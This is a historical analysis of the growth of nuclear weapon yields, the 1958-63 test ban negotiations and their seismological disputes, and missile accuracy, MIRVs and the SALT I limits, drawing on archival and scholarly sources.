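More than half of the doublings up to 1954 came from one test, Mike, which marked the move to fusion, so yields arguably never grew at the speed the 11-month figure describes. The figure is also very sensitive to the dates chosen. Measuring from May 1951 to Bravo gives a doubling time of under six months, while measuring from 1945 to the Tsar Bomba gives 17 months.

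Fission weapons provide a cleaner series because their energy source stayed the same. The largest American fission test, in November 1952, yielded 500 kilotons, up from 21 kilotons in 1945, which is a doubling about every 19 months. Even without fusion, yields grew very fast by the standards of most technologies, though at little more than half the speed that the 11-month figure suggests.

Between 1945 and May 1951, the record yield doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, going from 225 kilotons to Mike's 10.4 megatons would have taken a little over nine years, but it took eighteen months. Mike therefore falls just short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts set as its minimum for a jump. Fusion multiplied the record yield by 46, but the earlier trend was already steep. Because only a few earlier records set that trend, the estimate could easily be off by several years.

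The people working on the weapons expected Mike, although nobody could have predicted it from the trend in earlier yields. Late in 1951 RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, learned from Los Alamos that weapons of one to 25 megatons might be available within a few years. It reported the implications to the Air Staff and the Defense Secretary's office in March 1952, seven months before the test. The forecast proved good, since the Mk-41 later reached 25 megatons. Officials outside that circle, including any drafting rules, would have had only the public record of fission bombs to go on.

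### The yield-to-weight ratio

Fat Man's yield-to-weight ratio was about 0.004 kilotons per kilogram. The Mk-41 weighed 4,840 kg and yielded 25 megatons, or about 5.2 kilotons per kilogram. The ratio rose about 1,200 times between August 1945 and September 1960, which is a little over ten doublings, or one about every 18 months.

This is close to the 17 months for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data, and far faster than the 3–13% a year that Koh and Magee found for energy technologies, even though a bomb also releases energy.

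The objection about fusion is weaker here because the improvement was spread more evenly. Theodore Taylor, an American weapon designer whose 1987 article Wellerstein quotes, put the top ratio for pure fission warheads at about 0.1. If the high-yield fission bombs of 1953 reached that level, fission alone had improved the ratio more than twentyfold in eight years, doubling it about every 21 months.

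The first mass-produced thermonuclear bombs, in late 1954, weighed 21 tons and yielded 10 to 20 megatons, or about 0.5 to 1 megaton per ton of weight. The change from fission to fusion therefore accounts for two to three and a half of the ten doublings. The rest came from improvements to fission bombs before the change and to thermonuclear bombs after it. From 1954 to 1960, the ratio of yield to weight doubled every 21 to 31 months, depending on the yield assumed for the 1954 bombs.

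Fusion fuel's greater energy content explains only a small part of the improvement. Completely reacted, a kilogram of fusion fuel releases about 50 kilotons and a kilogram of fission fuel about 17. That is a threefold difference, while the best thermonuclear weapons had about 60 times the yield-to-weight ratio of the best fission weapons. Most of the gain came because a thermonuclear bomb can be made much more powerful without becoming proportionally heavier.

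A smooth doubling time therefore summarizes yield-to-weight reasonably well but is misleading for yield. Neither doubling time would have been a safe basis for a forecast in 1960.

### The ceiling

Taylor wrote in 1987 that the best thermonuclear warheads had reached about six kilotons per kilogram and that this was probably close to the practical limit. A bomb blows itself apart before all its fuel has reacted, and it must also carry a good deal of weight that is not fuel. If the ratio had kept doubling every 18 months after 1960, it would have passed six within months and the theoretical maximum for pure fusion, 50 kilotons per kilogram, by about 1965. Instead, the highest ratio stopped rising, and according to Wellerstein, the Mk-41, which the United States began to retire in 1963, was the most efficient weapon the country ever stockpiled.

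Physics alone may not have stopped them. Wellerstein reports that in 1961 American officials were confident of building a 100-megaton weapon weighing 13,600 kg, or about 7.4 kilotons per kilogram. After Dominic they thought that 50 megatons might fit into 4,500 kg, which would be 11 kilotons per kilogram, almost double Taylor's limit. Nobody built either weapon, so the estimates deserve some caution, but they suggest that the limit was partly due to a lack of demand.

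Demand for very large nuclear weapons was weak. The Tsar Bomba weighed 27 tons and measured eight metres by two. Park (2023), in *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*, calls it impractical for a ballistic missile. The Soviet Union tested it at half its design yield of 100 megatons, and even the full yield would have been less than four megatons per ton of weight. Missiles were also becoming more accurate, so a smaller explosion could destroy the same target.

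Designers therefore turned to smaller warheads. Wellerstein places the weapons in today's American stockpile between 0.1 and 3 kilotons per kilogram, and especially between 2 and 3. The Titan II warhead, at about 2.5, fits that range. His example of a modern missile warhead, the W-76, yields 100 kilotons from 164 kg, or only about 0.6 kilotons per kilogram. The W-76 was valuable because a submarine's missile could carry several of them.

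Smaller warheads kept improving after the overall record stopped, though much more slowly. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* compares a 1956 artillery shell with a 1981 cruise missile warhead that weighs about the same and yields more than 20 times as much, which means yield doubled about every six years. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because an artillery shell has to fit a gun barrel.

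The yield-to-weight ratio also leaves out some of what the military wanted, such as portability. A soldier could carry the 27-kg land mine, but at its lowest setting its ratio was about 0.0004, a tenth of Fat Man's.

### Turnover after the records stopped

Design turnover peaked after performance did. Between June and December 1964, the United States was producing 17 types of warhead at once for 23 weapon systems, the most in its history. At several points in the late 1970s it was producing only one. By then the total yield of the arsenal had fallen far below its 1960 peak of about 20,000 megatons. Retiring one type of bomb, the B36, removed about 9,400 megatons between August 1961 and January 1962.

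Norris attributes much of the variety to competition between the armed services, each of which wanted its own nuclear weapons. By the mid-1980s the Air Force had used 43 types, the Navy and Marine Corps 34 and the Army 21, with some types shared. Norris and colleagues also cite the rivalry between Los Alamos and a second design laboratory, Livermore. Norris also blames the belief that technical superiority would bring security, which led each side to answer the other's advances with new weapons.

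In the mid-1950s the United States built about 7,000 nuclear warheads for air-defence missiles, partly because mistaken intelligence had overstated the size of the Soviet bomber force. The Soviet Union turned out to have about 160 of these bombers, and the United States began withdrawing the warheads almost as soon as it had made them.

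## When the science changed during the talks: the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 and began to negotiate a permanent ban. Bombs had been improving very fast, but the changes that upset the talks came from seismology, the study of waves that travel through the ground. New measurements changed the technical basis for the agreement before negotiators had finished writing it. The measurements reached Geneva within weeks of the opening session, and the governments were still arguing about what they meant years later.

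Public demand for a ban came mainly from fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that explosions throw into the air. The Bravo test of 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and radioactive rain from a Soviet test fell on Japan later that year. The Soviet government wanted to stop testing first and arrange checks later, but the American government wanted checks in place before it signed anything, because it thought a closed society could test in secret. In June 1957 Soviet diplomats agreed to accept control posts on Soviet soil, but it was still unclear whether such posts could detect secret tests.

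### A network designed from one explosion

Tests in the air and under water are hard to hide, because they send out sound and radio waves or leave debris that aircraft can collect. Only the shaking of the ground reveals a deep underground test. By the summer of 1958 scientists had just one fully contained underground explosion to learn from, the American Rainier test, fired in Nevada on 19 September 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons.

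*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), whose title refers to a comprehensive test ban treaty, describes how little the Rainier test settled about how far away a test could be detected. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles (about 400 km) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km because of a recording made in Alaska. But that recording contained many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours, and nobody could have identified the bomb from it alone.

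Detecting an event means noticing it above the background noise, while identifying it means deciding whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. About ten earthquakes a day shake the ground as strongly as Rainier did. In 1958 scientists accepted only one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground up at every station, whereas an earthquake should move it up at some stations and down at others. One clear downward movement would therefore prove that an event was an earthquake.

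The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

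The conference recommended a network similar to the one Penney had proposed, but it did not settle who could order an inspection. Western delegates wanted every unexplained event to be inspected, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), a history that draws on interviews with most of the American scientists involved, judges the experts' technical work about as good as the knowledge of the time allowed. It is more critical of how the American government used that work. Scientists with very few instructions had in effect decided how small an explosion the United States needed to be able to detect, and had tied that threshold to one particular detection network. The Americans also thought the conference would establish whether a treaty was feasible, while the Soviets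 thought it was a formality on the way to one.

### The Hardtack II data

Formal talks opened on 31 October 1958. The United States had finished its Hardtack II test series the day before. The series included seven or eight underground explosions, depending on the source. According to Jacobson and Stein, only two of these, Logan (five kilotons) and Blanca (about 20 kilotons), gave enough data for a proper analysis.

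American seismologists used these shots to reassess Rainier and lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which one extra unit means waves ten times as large. The seven stations used for the first estimate turned out to give unusually high readings, and the analysts had disregarded three others at similar distances that had recorded nothing. The first movement of the ground was also weaker than expected. The seismologists now thought the signal had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice, for them to read the direction of that movement reliably.

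The change in magnitude was only about half the stated margin of error of 0.4. The scientists who first briefed Western diplomats in Geneva, in late November, thought it fell within experimental error. Officials in Washington soon took it more seriously. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* for a meeting planned for 30 December includes a finding by government seismologists that the experts' claims for five kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told the meeting that explosions were hardly any harder to detect but had become harder to identify. He also warned that further tests could raise or lower the estimates.

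The American delegation gave the Soviet side the news on 5 January 1959. The experts had expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that the network could not distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion, and the new American estimate was at least ten times higher. Later that month Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told a Senate subcommittee that the number was probably 700 to 3,000, of which at least 100 would be in the Soviet Union and China. The lower magnitude probably explains little of this increase, because a shift of 0.19 adds only about 60% to the number of earthquakes by the counts that American officials used until 1962. The weaker first movement must have caused most of it.

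Soviet diplomats refused to discuss the new data. Semyon Tsarapkin, their chief negotiator, argued that either side could produce "endless so-called new scientific data" whenever it suited them. He had a point, since negotiators may never finish a treaty that every new experiment can reopen. But the Americans were being asked to sign a text whose numbers they now believed were wrong.

In March 1959 both sides accepted an article requiring a review of the monitoring system two years after the treaty took effect, with yearly reviews possible after that. The article allowed the network to change after signature, but the two sides disagreed about changing it before. The Soviet side considered the review article enough, while the American side did not want to begin with a system it already thought inadequate.

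### Muffled explosions

Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, meanwhile worked out a way to hide a test. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and so sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the blast would reach the walls too weak to deform them permanently. Latter calculated that this effect, known as decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton test would then look like a one-kiloton test, and the Geneva network would miss it.

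The theory was easy to suspect because it began with a suggestion from Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and a prominent opponent of the ban. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. But Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly favoured a ban, checked the theory, accepted it and presented it to the Soviet scientists alongside Latter.

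Nobody had tried it with a nuclear weapon. A second State Department *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, from July 1959, records an estimate that hiding a ten-kiloton explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic metres and cost $2 million to $4 million. Chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine, which began that December, broadly supported the theory but suggested a muffling factor well below 300. In 1962 American engineers allowed a year and $3.2 million to build a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig the cavity. They were also working openly, while a country cheating on a ban would have had to dig in secret.

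The White House had already appointed a panel under the scientist Lloyd Berkner to see whether better instruments could fix the weaknesses of the Geneva network. In March 1959 the panel reported that raising the number of seismometers at each post from 10 to 100 would make the first movement much easier to read, and that unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. It thought a country testing in secret could realistically weaken the signal about tenfold.

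So the technical problem had a plausible solution within three months. But that solution required many more instruments on Soviet soil, and Tsarapkin told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that his country could never accept so many unmanned stations.

The panel also called for much more research. Before 1960 American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Project Vela then increased government funding for the field more than thirtyfold and paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Officials gave the Defense Department overall responsibility for Vela in April 1959, but the first work order came only in October. Jacobson and Stein describe the department as less than enthusiastic about a ban. They point out that the United States moved faster to test whether cheating would work than to test whether the network could be improved.

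### The same data, read two ways

In November 1959 the Soviet government finally sent scientists to discuss the Hardtack II results. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, uses the transcripts to show that the two delegations disagreed about the American seismograph, the mathematics of decoupling and which readings to include. For the Blanca test, the Americans averaged all the readings and got a magnitude of 4.8. The Soviets left out stations at distances where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves, along with two others that had given low readings, and got 5.1.

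They also used different formulas to turn yield into magnitude. With Y as the yield in kilotons and a logarithm to base 10, the formulas were:

American: magnitude = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: magnitude = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton test, the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The gap mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviets first said 7,400 and later 3,000.

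Neither formula was clearly right. A 1981 relation for the Nevada site gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two. A 1992 relation for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, gives 4.45, which is even higher than the Soviet scientists had claimed. The comparison is rough because the magnitude scales in use did not quite match. Still, the Soviet figure was closer for the territory that worried the Americans most, although in 1959 nobody had yet tested underground there.

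Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about the ban. He found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to stress disagreement. With so few measurements, people could argue in good faith for the answer that suited their government. The talks ended in December without a joint conclusion.

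### Thresholds, quotas and the end of the moratorium

If scientists could not identify small explosions, a treaty could permit them. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and under water, along with all underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and a joint research programme, provided that everyone also temporarily stopped testing below the threshold.

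The threshold would have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American ones, which neither side expected. By the later relations between magnitude and yield, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. There was a hint of this on 3 March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. Soviet scientists reported waves as strong as those of a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Latter said he did not accept the claim because they had given no confirming details.

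The number of inspections was harder to settle. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had suggested an annual quota, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in April 1959. Khrushchev wanted a small number fixed by political agreement, while the Americans wanted the number to depend on how many suspicious events the network recorded.

This was a dispute about who should bear the risk of scientific error. If the quota were a percentage and the earthquake estimates proved too low, the Soviet Union would have to admit far more foreign inspectors than it had expected. With a fixed quota, the same error would leave more suspicious events unexamined, and the United States would have to accept the doubt. Jacobson and Stein think the Soviet Union would have been very unlikely to sign a treaty under which 20 inspections a year might become several hundred.

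The three powers stopped testing so that they could negotiate, but the moratorium also prolonged the scientific uncertainty by halting the underground explosions that could have settled their scientists' arguments. Project Vela included plans for small nuclear shots to calibrate the instruments, but the two sides could not agree on safeguards to keep the shots from doubling as weapons tests, and the United States postponed them indefinitely. From November 1958 to September 1961, seismologists had to rely mostly on data from the earlier Rainier, Logan and Blanca tests and from chemical explosions.

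On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had evidently been preparing for some time. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. Until then, its weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked as if they were planning to break the moratorium. The talks in Geneva ended in January 1962, and a larger disarmament conference took up the subject in March.

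New data made test detection look easier in some ways and harder in others. In December 1961 the United States fired a three-kiloton device named Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico. Scientists had expected salt to weaken the signal, but the waves were stronger than those from the earlier Logan test and reached Japan and Sweden. However, the first estimate of Gnome's depth was about 130 km, when it was actually around 350 metres, and an event at the estimated depth would have been classified as an earthquake. Better records from Project Vela then cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

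As the estimates fell, the American government asked for fewer inspections. The table gives the annual number on Soviet territory.

| Date | American proposal | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Early 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| June 1963 | 7 | None |

The gap had narrowed from 17 inspections to about four when Khrushchev withdrew his offer. Washington might have rejected even a compromise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, said that seven inspections would not deter cheating, and many senators had similar doubts.

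### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. For the first time he did not also ask for a halt to underground testing. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July, and the delegations initialled a text ten days later. Foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

The talks moved quickly in large part because the Limited Test Ban Treaty did not ban all underground tests or set up inspections. It permits underground tests as long as their debris stays within the testing country's borders, and each party monitors the others with its own instruments, without inspectors or control posts. In 1958 the experts had found few difficulties in detecting tests in the air or under water, and telling these tests from earthquakes did not require a network of seismometers. Seismologists could therefore keep revising their estimates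 without affecting the treaty's terms.

The negotiators also had a draft to work from, which the Western powers had published in August 1962. They spent two of the ten days on the withdrawal clause. The American delegation tried to reopen the question of a complete ban and asked for a meeting between its seismologist, Frank Press, and Soviet colleagues. Soviet officials replied that those colleagues were all out of town or busy. The delegation gave up after a few days.

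The American Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs supported it on conditions that included an extensive programme of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Richards and Zavales conclude that it did little to restrain weapons development. Over the next thirty years the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

### What seismologists learned afterwards

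To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts of 1958 had relied on whether the ground first moved up or down, but this worked poorly because noise often hides the first movement. A better method compares waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that spread along its surface. For interior waves of the same strength, an earthquake produces much larger surface waves than an explosion does. A paper reporting this for more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions appeared in June 1963, a month before the Moscow talks and too late to influence them.

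Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Of the events of magnitude 4.5 and above, 90% could be identified as earthquakes by their depth or their position at sea alone, and comparing the waves could settle the rest. Romney had estimated 100 or more confusing earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China, but Richards and Zavales put the real number at approximately zero. They also estimate that the 1958 network, which was never built, could have monitored events about ten times weaker than the standard required.

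Their verdict covers only tests that nobody tried to muffle, although they think muffling by decoupling is much less practical than people feared in 1963. The 1960s stations would also have needed reinforcement in Europe and Asia. The knowledge behind the verdict came largely from monitoring the underground tests that the treaty allowed, so a complete ban in 1960 would have left seismologists with far fewer explosions to study, though with a much better network for studying them.

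### Technical and political causes of the delay

The Moscow treaty came nearly 57 months after the first talks opened in October 1958. The time the two sides took to adapt to the new science is a rough measure of its effect. The United States presented the Hardtack II data in January 1959, and in March 1960 the Soviet Union accepted a threshold that took them into account. That was a little over 14 months, or about a quarter of the total. This probably understates the effect, because the later bargaining over inspections also depended on how many earthquakes looked like bombs.

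Politics also accounted for some of those 14 months. The Soviet government refused for most of 1959 to let its scientists examine the data. The American panel that advised on a test ban in early 1958 had no seismologist, and the US government had spent very little on the science that its own conditions required. Earlier research would have exposed some of the errors before the talks began.

Jacobson and Stein conclude that the control of weapons technology is mainly a political and diplomatic question, and the history of the partial ban supports them. American officials had already listed an atmosphere-only ban as an option by December 1958. Eisenhower proposed one in April 1959, and Khrushchev rejected it because it would let the arms race continue underground. When he accepted a similar ban four years later, no discovery in seismology had removed that objection. But the Cuban missile crisis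 had frightened both governments, the Soviet Union had fallen out with China, and both superpowers had got most of what they wanted from testing large weapons in the atmosphere.

It is harder to judge whether better seismology would have led to a complete ban. If American officials had known in 1959 what seismologists knew ten years later, they would have had little reason to ask for 20 inspections a year, and three might have been enough. But the Soviet government never agreed to a control body that could act against its wishes, and important parts of the American government did not want to stop testing at all. Better data would have taken away opponents' best argument but might not have changed their minds. The scientific dispute probably did more to keep underground tests out of the treaty than to delay the treaty itself.

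## Improvements that numerical limits missed: missile accuracy and multiple warheads

The partial test ban left both superpowers free to improve the missiles that carried their warheads. The SALT I ceilings, agreed in 1972, limited the number of launchers but not improvements to the weapons themselves, such as landing closer to the target or being ready to fire sooner.

Replacing a missile's single warhead with six is an improvement in quality if one counts missiles, but a sixfold increase in quantity if one counts warheads.

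### Missile generations

Germany began firing the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, at Paris and London in September 1944. The Soviet R-7, the first ICBM, could fly about 25 times as far. The American Atlas followed in 1959. All three used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews had to fuel them shortly before launch. Preparing an R-7 took hours. Minuteman, which entered service in 1962, burned solid fuel that could be stored in the missile, so a crew could launch one from its silo within minutes.

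| Missile | Date | Range | Readiness | CEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | 1944 | 320 km | Fuelled before launch | Several km |
| R-7 | 1957 (test) | 8,000 km | Hours of preparation | Several km |
| Atlas D | 1959 | 10,200 km | Fuelled before launch | 0.8 km (radio guidance) or 2.3 km (inertial) |
| Minuteman I | 1962 | 10,200 km | Always fuelled | 1.1–1.5 km |
| Minuteman II | 1965 | 11,700 km | Always fuelled | 0.48 km |
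| Minuteman III | 1970 | Over 13,000 km | Always fuelled | 0.1–0.2 km (in 2013) |
| Peacekeeper | 1986 | Over 9,600 km | Always fuelled | 0.04–0.09 km |

The Atlas accuracy figures are calculations from a 1960 engineering study, *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System*. The Minuteman I figure comes from the encyclopedia article *LGM 118 Peacekeeper*, which takes it from a history of missile guidance by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. The Minuteman II figure comes from a similar article, *Minuteman missile*, and the Minuteman III estimate comes from a table by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2013).

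On these figures, Atlas with radio guidance was more accurate than the first Minuteman, which came three years later. Radio guidance relies on ground stations that steer the missile during its ascent, and an enemy could attack or jam them. Minuteman's inertial guidance used onboard instruments and needed no outside signal. The US Air Force accepted a larger miss distance in exchange for guidance that an enemy could not interfere with. CEP was therefore only one of several qualities the designers were trying to improve.

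### How fast accuracy improved

Swapping the start and end values in the doubling-time formula gives a halving time. Minuteman's CEP fell from about 1.3 km (the middle of the published range) in 1962 to 0.48 km in 1965. That is 1.4 halvings in three years, or about one every two years. Progress then slowed, and CEP halved every six to nine years between Minuteman II and Peacekeeper, depending on which Peacekeeper figure one uses. From 1962 to 1986 overall, it halved every five to six years.

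Soviet figures come from archives that opened after the Cold War. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) lists the accuracy of each missile, using the papers of an adviser to the Soviet leadership. For three versions of the same heavy missile, the R-36M, the CEP was 0.7 km in 1974, 0.37 km in 1979 and 0.22 km in 1988. It halved in a little over five years at first, then fell at a rate of one halving every 12 years. The average over the whole period was one halving every 8.4 years. Accuracy at full range was probably somewhat worse than these figures, because the 1970s test flights covered about 6,300 km and a missile aimed at an American base would have flown 8,000 to 9,000 km.

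These rates are lower than those for nuclear warheads in the 1950s, but a small change in CEP matters a great deal against a target such as a concrete silo. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield, so halving the miss distance does as much as multiplying the yield by eight, which is three doublings. By this measure, better accuracy was worth a doubling of yield roughly every two years on the American side and every three years on the Soviet side. The record yield-to-weight ratio had stopped rising by about 1960, so better accuracy was by then the main way to make a warhead of a given weight more dangerous to a silo.

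*Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1993) argues that missile accuracy improved because particular organisations worked for decades to improve it, not because improvement was inevitable. Makers of aircraft navigation systems used related instruments, but their customers wanted them cheap, small and reliable, and accepted errors of about a mile for each hour of flight. The extreme accuracy of missiles came from an alliance between a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Air Force officers who wanted to hit Soviet silos. France and China, which had no such plans, did not pursue accuracy in the same way. The US Navy at first resisted a more accurate guidance system for its submarine missiles, partly because it would have added complexity and partly because the Navy aimed to threaten cities, which are easy to hit.

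*Inventing Accuracy* accepts that physics sets limits but argues that the pace of improvement depended on money, careers and military plans, so political decisions could change it. MacKenzie also suggests that a treaty could have affected accuracy by limiting flight tests. Nobody can be confident of a missile's CEP without them, so a limit would have made claims of high accuracy harder to believe.

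### Multiple warheads and the start of SALT

MIRVs are the clearest test of whether negotiators could have limited a qualitative improvement in time. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. A missile that releases several warheads gives the interceptors more targets than they can handle and multiplies the firepower of an existing silo at low cost.

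*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American government archives to reconstruct what followed. In January 1967 State Department officials proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the ban would need inspectors on Soviet soil, although there was evidence that satellites could verify compliance. American intelligence expected to detect MIRV flight tests but not to count the warheads on a missile in its silo, so an effective ban had to come before testing finished.

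The first American flight test took place on 16 August 1968. Johnson hoped to open arms talks that autumn, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days later ended the plan. Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and took until November to prepare a position and begin talks.

By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests of its land-based missile and scheduled 21 more over the next year. In April Senator Edward Brooke had asked Nixon to propose an immediate halt to testing by both sides. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, went further with a plan he called "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen the number of missiles and banned MIRVs and ABM systems. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, advised against a halt, and Nixon forbade Smith to present his plan to the Soviets.

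SALT opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Nixon did not allow his delegation to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either. In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, but not on producing them, conditional on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet reply proposed a ban on production and deployment, but not on testing, and rejected inspections. Each side's proposal would have let it do what it most needed. The United States, with its tests almost complete, could have gone on building the weapons, and the Soviet Union could have started testing them.

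The United States completed its tests that summer, and the Minuteman III missile, which carried three warheads, entered service the same year. By then, a ban on flight tests alone would have preserved an American lead, so the Soviet government was interested only in a ban that also covered production and deployment.

### What SALT I counted

The two governments signed SALT I, a five-year interim agreement, in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed the United States 1,054 launchers for ICBMs and 656 for submarine missiles, and the Soviet Union 1,607 and 740. It did not limit the number of warheads. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote in a June letter that the American launchers carried about 5,900 warheads and the more numerous Soviet launchers about 3,700.

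Kissinger told senators the same month that the United States would keep its lead in warheads while the agreement lasted, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. But he and Nixon misjudged how fast it would do so. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973. It began deploying them in 1974, four years after the United States did, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force.

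Podvig's figures show that launcher counts missed most of the growth in Soviet ICBM warheads, which increased fivefold between 1970 and 1990 while launchers increased by 11%. Leaving out the oldest types, the Soviet Union had 1,254 ICBM launchers in 1970, each with a single-warhead missile. In 1990 it had 1,398 launchers, and multiplying the missiles of each type by their warheads gives a total of about 6,450 warheads. At that rate, the number of warheads doubled every eight or nine years.

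By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 ICBM warheads on the 1,054 launchers the agreement allowed, and the Soviet land-based force soon had more warheads. The United States stayed ahead in total strategic warheads, which makes Kissinger's promise to the senators less wrong than it first appears. But accurate multiple warheads on land-based missiles gave an advantage to whichever side fired first, because one missile could destroy several of the other side's silos, each holding a missile with several warheads.

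In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to accept a freeze on testing Soviet land-based MIRVs, while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger privately described the American position as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and the new American president, Gerald Ford, agreed in outline that each side could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles, well above the number either side had then deployed. On 3 December, at a press briefing on the agreement, Kissinger said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970.

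### Fear of an improvement nobody could count

American intelligence knew the size of the Soviet force well but found its accuracy much harder to judge. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its MIRV missiles, and American analysts put their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners, working from their own test results, put it at 350 to 400 metres. Soviet missiles with a CEP of 220 metres entered service only in the late 1980s.

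The difference mattered because, under the American estimate, two warheads aimed at each silo would soon have been enough to destroy most of the American land-based force. Bunn and Tsipis describe how this calculation led to the idea of a "window of vulnerability", which became the main justification for the Peacekeeper missile and the submarine-launched Trident II. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, participants in the American debate around 1980 simply assumed that a missile fired 6,000 miles could land within 600 feet (about 180 metres) of its target.

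Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached the required capability in 1991, a decade after American intelligence concluded it had. Forecasts of warhead numbers were also often too high. In 1974 American analysts projected between 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500, with no growth after that. Because the agreement did not restrict the qualities that mattered most, each government had to guess at them, and the American guesses made Soviet technology seem to advance faster than it did.

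### Did the technology outrun the talks?

One explanation for the failure to limit MIRVs is that the technology developed faster than diplomats could negotiate. Testing began 15 months before SALT opened and finished within about eight months after, while the negotiators took two and a half years to produce an agreement. By then a ban on flight tests would have been useless. Kissinger's regret fits this account, since he implied that he had not understood in time what MIRVs would do.

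Archival evidence instead favours the explanation that Nixon and Kissinger understood the consequences and chose to keep the weapon. The arms control agency predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its heavy missiles by 1978. That June, Kissinger received a memorandum calculating that 400 such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads. By 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles carrying more than 3,000 warheads, though across three types of missile and with less accuracy than the memorandum feared. It had put eight warheads on its heavy missile by 1974, four years before the predicted date. Officials therefore misjudged when Soviet deployment would begin but predicted its scale closely.

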